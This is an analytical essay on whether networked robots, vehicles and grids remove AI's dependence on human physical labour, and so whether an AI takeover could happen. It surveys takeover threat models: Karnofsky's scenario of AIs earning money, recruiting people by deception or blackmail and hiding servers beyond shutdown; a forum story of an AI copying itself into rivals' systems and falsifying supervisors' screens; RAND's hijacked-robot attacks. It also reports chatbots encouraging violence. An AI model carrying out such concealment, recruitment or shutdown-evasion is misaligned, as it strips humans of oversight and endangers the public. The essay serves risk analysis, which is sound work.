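# Software-controlled machines and the physical-world bottleneck on AI takeover

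## What the physical-world bottleneck is, and which machines count

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who study AI takeover ask whether one such system, or many together, could gain power over humanity that humanity could not win back. Software can write, calculate and persuade, but it depends on people to replace a blown fuse and do thousands of similar physical jobs. The physical-world bottleneck, a common reason for doubting that AI could take over, is the claim that this dependence makes a takeover impossible.

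Networked computers increasingly control cars, drones, warehouse robots, laboratory instruments and parts of the electricity grid. Whether this trend removes the bottleneck depends on what the machines can do, who can command them, and what a misaligned AI would use them for.

### The argument in its simplest form

An AI runs on chips, which need electricity. The chips, the buildings that house them and the power stations that supply them all wear out. People generate the power, replace failed parts and make new chips. If people stopped doing this work, the AI would stop running. People can also shut it down deliberately by cutting the power.

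In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the upkeep as a continuous fight against entropy, much like a living body's. She and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how long AI will depend on humans in their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* The work also extends far beyond the data centre. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. He points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

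The argument combines two claims. The first is that an AI needs physical work that only people can do. The second is that people could withhold that work or shut the AI down, and would do so in time. The first can be true while the second is false. Governments depend on farmers for food, but that dependence does not let farmers rule them. Conversely, an engineer at a substation could still cut the electricity to an AI that has enough robots to repair its own data centres.

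The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the general case for worrying about AI takeover into six premises. The first four cover whether people will build capable systems that seek power in unintended ways. Physical means matter to the fifth, which holds that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. Carlsmith treats it as far from certain that a system that seeks power will get and keep it. He lists factors that would affect whether it does, including hacking, human labour, destructive capacity and automated infrastructure. Other things equal, he writes, factories, laboratories, drones, vehicles and grids that run automatically seem much easier for a misaligned AI to control than ones that need human input and labour.

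### From a server to a moving part

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, valve, brake or circuit breaker. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as the mechanism by which a control system acts on its environment, and notes that the control system may be a fixed circuit, a computer program or a human being. A software-controlled machine is one whose actuators are controlled by a computer that can be reached over a network. An old lathe does not count, because only the person at the switch can start its motor.

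A driverless car shows how a command travels. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the link between the company's cars and its remote staff, and an older safety report, Waymo (2020), describes what happens inside the car. Suppose that a car meets a blocked lane:

1. The on-board software classes the situation as ambiguous and sends a request to a remote centre over an encrypted mobile connection.
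2. A member of staff suggests a path around the obstacle. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way for a centre in the United States and 250 for one abroad.
3. The on-board computer compares the suggestion with current conditions on the road, then accepts, delays or rejects it.
4. The planner, which is the part of the software that plots the car's path, selects the exact trajectory, speed and steering.
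5. The command passes along an internal data network to the controllers for steering and braking. The network has a duplicate, so that one broken connector does not leave the car without control.
6. A motor turns the steering, and the car moves.

The details of the internal network come from an earlier generation of Waymo's vehicles. In that design, the car makes every driving decision on board, and a companion paper, Waymo (2020), says the vehicles do not need a constant connection to operate safely. Someone who controlled only the remote-advice link would therefore have little control over the car.

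Remote staff have little direct control over driverless vehicles, though the amount varies by company. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles what their remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its design allows no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. May Mobility, a driverless transit company, likewise gives its remote staff no access to those controls. Tesla allows teleoperation, or direct steering from a distance, as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is at or below 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training when it replied.

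These are the companies' own accounts. All of them also said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office reported that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

Software updates give far more control over a car's motors than suggestions from a remote centre, which affect one car at one junction and which the car may reject. Waymo is a fleet operator, a company whose central servers monitor, instruct and update many machines at once. An over-the-air update (new software sent through a wireless network) can replace the planner. Waymo tries new software on a few vehicles and then gradually extends it to the whole fleet. A bad update that passed the company's tests would change how every car drives, and the on-board check would offer no protection because the update would replace that too.

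People near a machine can sometimes take control of it from its software. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin, a police officer took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off one car's self-driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. In the meantime, an ambulance had taken another route. Stopping many cars, or doing it without the company's help, would probably be harder.

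### Three routes to physical action

An AI could act physically through people. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to get human labour. Cotra and Lee discuss a more organised version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee accepts that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, though he doubts people would put up with it.

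An AI could also act through machines that other people own. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), compares the world's robots to arms and legs for which AI could eventually serve as the brain. Currently, many industrial robots lack the autonomy and reasoning of AI agents, and many AI agents have no body (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, *Embodied AI*, 2025). An AI that took control of a welding arm, for example, could use it only to weld whatever someone placed in front of it.

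The remaining route is machines built for the AI's own purposes, in factories it directs openly or through a company it controls. This route is the slowest to start because someone has to build the first factory, but it is the only one that could supply machines not designed for another job.

An AI could use one route to advance another. With money, it could hire people to assemble robots, and if it controlled a vehicle fleet, it could use the fleet to move the parts. A forecast based on robots alone, or on the assumption that people would never cooperate, will miss these combinations.

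### Authorised access and breaking in

An AI has authorised access to a machine when the machine's owner has given the AI control of it. Without that access, the AI would have to break in through whatever defences the owner has set up.

*Example: an AI system at an electricity company*

An electricity company lets an AI system open and close circuits to balance the load on its network. One evening the system opens circuits it should have left closed, and a district loses power. The company's equipment correctly carries out each command, and every command comes from the system the company authorized, with no stolen password or forged message involved.

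Most of the protections that vehicle companies describe are meant to stop intruders. Waymo encrypts its communications and guards steering and braking against unauthorised commands. Tesla requires its remote staff to prove their identity with a hardware device before they connect to a car. These measures matter a good deal if an AI has to break in, and Carlsmith adds that a system's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time. They do much less against an AI that already holds the credentials. A limit on what any authorised party may order, such as Tesla's cap of 10 miles per hour, helps more in that case.

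Some cases fall between the two. An AI that writes code for a fleet operator is allowed to propose software changes but not to drive the cars. A harmful change would still reach the brakes if the reviewers missed it. Waymo says each release goes through extensive peer review and verification, so the bottleneck here is the reviewers' attention.

### What the machines would be for

"Takeover" covers several outcomes, and they need very different equipment. Three aims recur in the literature:

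- Disruption means stopping or damaging physical systems for a time. It calls for machines that are already in place and that do harm by stopping, switching off or getting in the way, such as vehicles on a busy road or breakers in a grid.
- Lasting control means holding power over people while still depending on some of their labour. It calls for machines that can watch, guard and threaten for years, along with enough cooperative people to keep them working.
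- Self-sufficiency means that AI systems and machines could maintain and reproduce themselves with no people alive. It calls for machines that can do every physical job in the supply chain, from mining quartz and making chips to building power stations and repairing the robots that do all this.

Cotra proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters and argues that AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. This reasoning is sound for an AI that must keep running to achieve its goals and judges its own position correctly. It is less reassuring about an AI that is indifferent to its survival or overestimates what its robots can do.

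Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. If so, the bottleneck could stop protecting against lasting control long before it stopped protecting against extinction. Evidence that AI systems could achieve one aim is often of little use in judging whether they could achieve another. For example, a hacked traffic system would show that disruption is possible, but it would be almost no evidence about whether robots can run a chip factory.

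### Why a count of machines settles nothing

Vermeer and colleagues open with a chart that adds together mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and note that the total is far larger than the US federal civilian and military workforce. This total is a weak measure of danger because it draws on market and sales figures, which do not show how many machines still work, and because it counts a toy-sized drone the same as a lorry.

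The rest of their paper offers a better test. It notes that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot. Their worst cases involve machines that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough on-board computing to run a very capable AI model. On-board computing matters because people may be able to cut the link to a robot that gets its instructions from elsewhere.

Endurance and upkeep deserve as much attention as these. Lee contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days with a human body that can work for decades. He also describes a robot that goes back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn out. A million such robots would need a large repair industry, and if people staffed it, the dependence on human labour would shift to repair work without shrinking.

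A machine's reach, meaning how much of the world it can affect from where it stands, also matters. A circuit breaker cannot move or grasp anything, but opening it can cut power to a neighbourhood, so it may matter more for disruption than a hundred humanoid robots in a warehouse. For self-sufficiency, the robots matter more, because somebody or something with hands has to replace the breaker when it fails. Even a machine that does 99 per cent of a job may still need a person to do the rest. Lee expects many tasks to stay like this, with people needed on site all over the world.

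Writers have drawn four different conclusions. Some hold that an AI could act through people and would need few machines. Others think that the machines already in use give AI the physical reach it would otherwise lack. More sceptical writers expect AI to depend on human labour for decades, while those who expect the fastest change believe that robots building robots will soon end that dependence.

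## The view that AI can act through people and needs few machines

Some writers accept that a misaligned AI would, for now, need people to do physical work for it, but they doubt that people would refuse, or would realise in time that they should.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to assume that AI systems are coordinating to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they would succeed. He sets aside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In his main example, the AIs can do whatever a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, and they are dangerous because there are so many of them.

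Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that can train one can run many copies. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The inputs are uncertain, but even if the result were ten times too high, there would be 30 million skilled workers, far more than any company employs.

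The AIs then gain physical power in four steps:

1. They earn money from research, inventions and financial trading, and spend some of it on more computers to run more copies.
2. They recruit people through deception, blackmail, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge.
3. They obtain property that is safe from shutdown. Human allies rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities see only property that belongs to people. Alternatively, the AIs exploit security holes in a company's servers and work for themselves while appearing to work for the company.
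4. From this base, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", they build factories, robots and military equipment, or take over equipment that belongs to others.

The argument depends most on the third step. Karnofsky acknowledges that before this step, people who recognised the threat could attack or switch off the few sites that house most of the servers. He thinks that after it, a headquarters could have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack, as they do with a small country.

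He also considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. A single AI there could break into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruit a few people and start earning money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of traders renting computers.

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by comparing them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about AIs as we would about such people. The comparison shows that an opponent without bodies on Earth would not be harmless. However, people on another planet would have their own food and power, and nobody here could switch them off. The comparison therefore leaves out AIs' dependence on humans, which is central to the physical-world bottleneck, and Karnofsky needs the third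 step to address it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume a much more capable AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", they argue that an AI stuck inside a computer could still be a threat, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it and because a superintelligence could design technology that needs little existing machinery.

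*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the technology. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide or less, and they can double in number in under a day. Their ribosomes assemble proteins from genetic instructions, much as a general-purpose factory would. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that since nature produced such machines by trial and error, a superintelligence could probably design better ones, which would copy themselves and join into structures as large as a power station. An AI that could do this would have little use for existing robots beyond the equipment of a biology laboratory.

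Algae are good evidence that self-copying machines are physically possible, but little evidence of how long it would take to design new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the work is mostly thinking and that the experiments would be quick. Hardly anyone has tried to check such guesses. In *the missing half of ai futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI calls for estimates of how much sooner AI labour could bring technologies like this one, and can name only one person who has published such an analysis, on solar power. Researchers at Forethought, who study how AI could speed up industry, put nanotechnology last in *The Industrial Explosion*, after human labour directed by AI and fully automated factories.

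Yudkowsky and Soares say their case does not need nanotechnology, and the takeover story in their book does not use it. Without nanotechnology, their case needs another way for the AI to get physical work done, and the obvious one is through people. A December 2025 review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

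### Can software persuade people to act?

The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* describes a test of persuasion that Yudkowsky ran in 2002. A person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours of online chat to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, but at least two let it out. The gatekeepers also knew that nobody would be harmed, so the result is better evidence of how firmly people hold to a resolution in conversation than of whether they would betray humanity.

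In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes an English criminal case in which Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it. He had a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The case shows that encouragement from a fairly simple chatbot can matter to someone who already intends to commit a crime. It does not show that software can recruit someone without that intention, because Chail was mentally ill and had formed the intention himself.

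### Can software hire people?

Paying people to act is easier to measure than persuading them. Krook points out that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited human supervision, can hire people through ordinary freelance sites once its user gives it a login and a bank card. In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where agents can search for people by skill and location and pay them for errands.

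*Example: a cold drink in Barcelona*

On 13 February 2026, an advertisement on the site asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. An account connected through the site's channel for AI agents posted what appears to be the same request. Anyone who took the job would have known the time, place and drink, but would have had to trust the agent about everything else.

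Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on the site on 20 February, about two weeks after it opened. There were only 303 listings, though the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Of the listings, 99 were posted through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so they may have posted some of the 99, but some accounts posted so quickly and repetitively that they were probably automated. One apparent agent offered $90 for someone to design a robot body. The median pay across the site was $25 per worker, and only 14 listings required the worker to be at a particular place.

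Very few people were hired. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, since a single listing can ask for hundreds of workers. Mehta and Deshkumar say in one passage that 295 places had been filled, but a rate in one of their tables implies about 100. Nine listings, mostly for social media campaigns, accounted for roughly two thirds of the 295. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site and earned nothing. Heise's *Rent a human* reports that people write some of the requests themselves and that some of the tasks are nonsense. By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page did not give the number of completed tasks.

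Agents rarely order physical services elsewhere either. *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that agents ordered 500 of the 320 million trips Uber and Uber Eats drivers made in the week of Halloween 2026, or one in 640,000. In November, United Airlines said it would ban agents from booking for customers. One of its reasons was that an agent cannot declare that a passenger's bag contains no explosives.

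These numbers are evidence against any claim that AI already commands a large human workforce, but much weaker evidence that it could not recruit one. The median listing on RentAHuman drew 29 applications, so the site had plenty of willing workers and too few employers. A misaligned AI that needed twenty couriers could probably hire them at current prices, but they would not bring it much closer to taking over.

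### Recruits who talk, refuse or fail

Guarding a secret data centre or assembling weapons requires much more of a recruit than buying a drink, and the people who do it will have time to wonder who employs them. Some will refuse, and others will take the money and do the job badly. A few may go to the police or demand more money for keeping quiet.

The chance of keeping a plan secret falls quickly as more people learn what it is for. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan in a given year, independently of the others. If 10 people know, the plan has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for the year. With 100 people the chance falls to about 37 per cent, and with 500 it is below 1 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is only an illustration. A lower rate would allow a larger group, but the chance of secrecy would still fall as the group grew.

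Those who think AI could act through people can reply that most recruits would not know the plan. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. Workers on RentAHuman see a task but not its purpose, and the site labelled nearly every listing as coming from a human, including all those that arrived through the software channels. A court cannot convict the software, and the law may not deter the workers either, because a person who unknowingly helps with a crime may not be guilty of it.

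This reply works best for small, separate tasks. A driver can deliver a crate without knowing what is in it, but the people who install the contents of a thousand crates will see what they are building. Hiring also leaves records. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven simple screening rules to the listings and flagged 52, of which 51 were abusive. A capable AI would word its listings more carefully, so the rules would catch fewer of them.

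Karnofsky replies instead that exposure might come too late or be too ambiguous to matter. People could see that a group of AIs was gathering resources and behaving badly but disagree about how dangerous it was. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. He also thinks that threats against a few political leaders or company heads could achieve as much as recruiting many ordinary people.

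These replies are much stronger once the AIs have a base that people cannot easily shut down. Before then, a single accountant who got scared and reported them might be enough to get their servers seized. A large base would also be hard to keep secret. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would first need robots and factories on the scale of the world economy, and concedes that hiding them could be difficult.

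The argument also depends on whether other AIs would join the takeover. Karnofsky assumes that AIs across the world coordinate, including many that people rely on for help. In that case, people trying to detect a plot would be using AIs that were part of it. If most AIs instead stayed loyal to people, they could search bank transfers, property records and job advertisements for signs of one, which would make secret recruiting much harder.

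### What more machines would change

Karnofsky expects companies and armed forces to routinely give AIs control of many cars, robots and drones, but he does not think the danger strictly depends on it. On this view, the spread of software-controlled machines makes a takeover easier but is not required for one.

It becomes easier mainly because machines can replace recruits. A driverless van, for example, removes the need for a driver who might become suspicious of the cargo or talk to a newspaper. In the calculation above, an AI that used machines in place of 90 of the 100 recruits who know about the plan would raise its chance of keeping it secret for a year from 37 to 90 per cent. Machines could also help with Karnofsky's third step. He writes that defending a piece of territory could be fairly straightforward if AIs already operated large numbers of military drones.

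How much the machines matter also depends on the AI's aim. A few paid or deceived people might be enough for disruption. Lasting control would take many more, though people living under it could be made to do much of the work. If the aim is self-sufficiency, recruits could build the first robot factories, and unskilled ones might be enough. In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines superintelligences coaching such workers through construction jobs by phone. But machines would eventually have to do every job the recruits had done.

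If this view is right, limits on robots and drones would make a takeover slower and riskier for an AI but would not rule it out. Checks on who rents large numbers of servers and who pays for physical work would apply earlier, while people could still switch the AI off.

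## The view that machines already in use give AI the reach it lacks

Other writers agree that a misaligned AI would need a way to act in the physical world without human help, because people might refuse to work for it or report it. They think ordinary commerce is already providing one. Farms buy drones to spray crops, transport companies run driverless cars, and warehouses install robots. An AI that could take control of enough of these machines would not have to build its own.

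*Example: a truck that never arrived*

*The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), by the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit that studies AI models for robots, describes a case now before the courts. Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck, its records and any witnesses. He went home because no truck came. The institute argues that a robot running such a model would have removed the human obstacle. However, a robot would have found no truck either, though it might have waited longer.

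### Robots as limbs awaiting a mind

The most detailed statement of this view comes from Vermeer and colleagues, the RAND researchers who compare robots to arms and legs. They warn that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving an adversary equipped with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They cite a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI could arrive before 2030, along with surveys in which researchers expected it later.

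A hijacked robot is dangerous partly because its owner has already let it into a home, a port or a hospital. Vermeer and colleagues therefore compare it to an insider, such as an employee who misuses a pass. The person or system giving the orders could be far away and hard to identify.

Most of the attackers they discuss are people. Their main table sets out what three kinds of attacker could do with hijacked robots and AGI, at four levels of harm:

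| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats to leaders, officials and their families | A sustained campaign | An insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Threats to rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

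The table has no row for a misaligned AI, but in the text Vermeer and colleagues place it beside the most capable adversaries and say it could coordinate attacks on the scale of a state's. That assumption is generous, because a hostile state has an army, territory and a population to support both, while a misaligned AI might have only the machines it had hijacked.

Vermeer and colleagues' most developed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Several kinds of machines damage nearby fuel stores, while driverless vehicles and trains block emergency routes. About a million people live or work in the area. The attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity and damage a significant share of the country's oil refining. They add that skilled repair workers might be scarce afterwards if robots had taken over much of the repair work.

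They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could contain much of the danger if companies applied them properly. Their proposals would mainly restrict the riskiest combinations of abilities.

### Mobility, hands and on-board computing

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough on-board computing to keep acting intelligently after people cut the connection. Mobility lets a robot leave the place where its owner put it. Hands let it use doors, tools and vehicles made for people, so a hijacker can give it jobs its maker never planned.

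Vermeer and colleagues point out that the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so buyers will want robots that combine them. Manufacturers also have reason to run the AI model on the robot itself. The Physical AI Safety Institute notes that this avoids delays and dropped connections but makes the model harder to protect than one on a company's guarded servers.

Robotic manipulation is the least developed ability. The institute wants more people to worry about robots, but it concedes that AI systems would currently find it easier to get people to do physical work than to do it with a robot. It reports that the newest robot models complete about 80 to 90 per cent of tasks in controlled tests. If each task succeeded independently, a plan that needed ten in a row would work about 35 per cent of the time at a 90 per cent success rate per task, and about 11 per cent of the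 time at 80 per cent.

The warning about "one software update" therefore applies differently to vehicles and to general-purpose robots. Cars and drones already have on-board computers, but they have no hands and can do little except move, carry loads and hit things. General-purpose robots could do much more, but an AI could not seize millions of them until companies had sold millions that worked.

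### The argument from ordinary weapons

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar view through a different argument. It responds to sceptics who see no plausible way for a computer program to end humanity. The post argues that modest improvements in drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons would be enough for an AI that could plan and coordinate their use much better than people can. On this view, the AI would not need the exotic inventions, such as self-copying nanotechnology, that some people cite in reply to the sceptics. The post compares this scenario to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which took better weapons and resistance to disease but nothing magical.

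The conquistadors arrived with bodies and weapons, though, and the AI in the post starts as a program on a supercomputer. It acquires machines in these stages:

1. A company relies on an AI adviser that it does not understand. The adviser gains control of the company and secretly copies itself into its rivals' systems.
2. It persuades one company to let it build useful drones and robots, which sell well.
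3. Within a few years, the major powers run their economies and armed forces on such machines.
4. The AI falsifies what human supervisors see on their screens, and attacks only when it no longer needs people.

The title refers to Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges while showing the technicians false readings. In most of the story, however, AI has authorised access to the machines because people hand them over to make money, and no single hijacking matters much. According to the post, automating the economy would be harder than killing people. The scenario therefore still requires an enormous amount of new machinery, even though it doesn't involve exotic weapons.

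One commenter objected that the story could not reach its last stage if people kept control of dangerous equipment, such as weapons, robot factories and laboratories that could make viruses. The commenter accepted that an AI might be persuasive enough to defeat such control, but said that intelligence alone does not guarantee this. Another called the post "exploratory engineering", a sketch of what could happen under stated assumptions rather than a forecast. That seems right, because the post gives no probability for any stage.

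### A weakness that many machines share

An AI that took over by hijacking machines would need to control many of them at once. Vermeer and colleagues say a sophisticated attacker could conceivably exploit a weakness common to many robots, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

Machines from one manufacturer often run the same software, so a weakness in a dominant supplier's software would be widespread. This is partly why Vermeer and colleagues worry about Chinese firms becoming the main suppliers of robots to the United States. Machines from different manufacturers could also share a weakness if their AI models were built from the same earlier model. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, developers often start from an existing model trained on images and text, then train it further to control a robot.

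Some evidence suggests that different robots share such weaknesses. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to behave dangerously without tampering with their hardware, even though the robots refused openly harmful orders. The experiment shows that safeguards designed for chatbots can fail in several kinds of robot. A mass hijacking would also require reaching thousands of robots at once, which the experiment does not show to be possible.

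The ports scenario requires even more, because it involves drones, road vehicles, robots and locomotives, which would probably come from different companies and run different software. The attacker would have to find several flaws and use them on the same day. An AI that already had authorised access to these fleets could avoid this problem, but only if their owners had all given control to the same AI or to AIs that cooperated.

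### Keeping control after discovery

Vermeer and colleagues describe robots doing great harm before the authorities could regain control, but they do not say how long that would take. Past cyberattacks offer some evidence. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that attackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects, and control over the target and what happens to it. Gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. Attackers need time to learn how an unfamiliar system works, and the more of it they try to affect, the more likely they are to make a mistake or be noticed.

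Stuxnet illustrates the trade-off. It took two to five years to develop and still spread beyond its target, according to *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* (Maschmeyer, 2022). The paper also examines five major Russian cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2018 and finds that four had no measurable strategic value. The exception was the NotPetya virus of 2017, which cost Ukraine about half a percentage point of GDP, but it spread so far because its makers lost control of it. In 2022, Russian hackers tried to cut Ukraine's electricity and failed because defenders found them first. Once defenders discover an intrusion, they can cut off the attackers' access, remove the hostile software and repair the flaw.

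This is good evidence about teams of human hackers, but it may be a poor guide to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) lists a shortage of experts among the reasons cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. An AI that could run thousands of skilled copies of itself would not have that shortage. A separate article in Lawfare suggests that automation could overcome the constraints that have held back major operations. An AI that already ran a fleet for its owner would also not need years to learn how the fleet worked.

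Robots could also be harder to recover than office computers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched the research group Convergent Robotics in 2026, point out that shutting down a fleet might mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would let a company stop its robots remotely but would also give attackers a way in.

Even so, the robots would have to recharge, and people could cut the electricity to the chargers, though this would also do them some harm. A few hours of control might be enough to cause disruption, but for lasting control the AI would have to hold its machines for years while people who knew about it tried to take them back.

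### From disruption to lasting control

Damaging a country is easier than ruling it. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Gartzke (2013) argues that cyberattacks rarely shift the balance of power unless the attacker follows them with physical force while the victim is still weakened. He therefore expects them to benefit already strong states more than weak challengers. A state that closed an enemy's ports could follow up with its navy, but a misaligned AI with no forces could not stop people from putting out the fires and reopening the ports.

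Those who fear hijacked robots could reply that the robots are the physical force. This is a fair objection to applying Gartzke's argument directly, since he wrote about attacks over the internet, not machines that can stand guard at a door. But most civilian machines are unarmed and built for other work. Military machines are best suited to holding power over people, and Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that a hostile state builds for war. Perlo and colleagues also concentrate on civilian uses, and observed in 2025 that armed forces did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat.

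An AI could try to rule by threat instead. Gartzke argues that an attacker has to show what it can do to make a threat believable, but this helps the victim find and repair the weakness. He adds that an attacker is safer if it stays anonymous, but then nobody can surrender to it. A misaligned AI that demanded obedience would have to reveal that it existed and then keep its machines working while governments hunted for it.

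Gradual dependence seems a likelier route to lasting control than a sudden hijacking. Alt and colleagues expect that as machines take over the physical work in a sector, companies will redesign workplaces around them and people will lose the skills to manage without them. They also argue that automated armed forces would weaken an old check on coups, which now need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers who can refuse. With enough military robots, a coup might need only a few people at the top, and an AI that ran those robots might need even fewer. This gradual route resembles the later stages described in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, and depends on how much control people choose to hand over.

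None of RAND's robot scenarios comes close to making an AI self-sufficient. Michael Vermeer sets a much higher bar for extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), which describes a separate RAND study of nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. His team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the aim, control of key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. Hijacked robots might help an AI control physical systems, but would not by themselves let it survive without people.

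Attacks with hijacked machines could make it harder for an AI to survive. If it relied on imported chips and spare parts, wrecking a port would damage its own supply. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggested that an AI could ignore food and medicine and automate only what it needed, such as computers, transport and mining. That would be a smaller job than replacing the whole economy, but it would still require making chips and extracting raw materials, which a fleet of hijacked cars and drones could not do.

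## The view that AI will depend on human labour for decades

Sceptics point out that somebody has to mine quartz, run chip plants and repair power lines. Hijacked cars and drones could not do this work, and the sceptics expect people to keep doing it for decades. Timothy B. Lee has argued this since 2023. The roboticist Rodney Brooks supports part of Lee's case with evidence about robot hands, and a RAND team found that wiping out humanity would be very hard even for a hostile AI.

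### Lee's argument and forecast

In a 2023 essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, replace failing servers or drive delivery trucks. He argued that an AI could not control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that it would start with none of them. Driverless trucks have since made the last example out of date, although Lee points out that a person still has to unload them.

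One reader raised Karnofsky's argument that AIs could earn money, recruit people and build an army. Lee replied by imagining an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. The AI would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI chose a remote island instead, it would have to build a port and an airport first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

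This is a strong reply to the idea of a secret army. It is weaker against a company that openly builds robots for paying customers, which could get permits and hire workers honestly. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he would keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. He concedes that people may lack the discipline to do this.

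In his 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee puts the chance that AI will become self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He describes his view as a strong intuition, which he formed by reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years.

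### Hands and the sense of touch

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can handle objects nearly as well as people. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) makes the fullest case for this doubt. Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, and his companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in the question.

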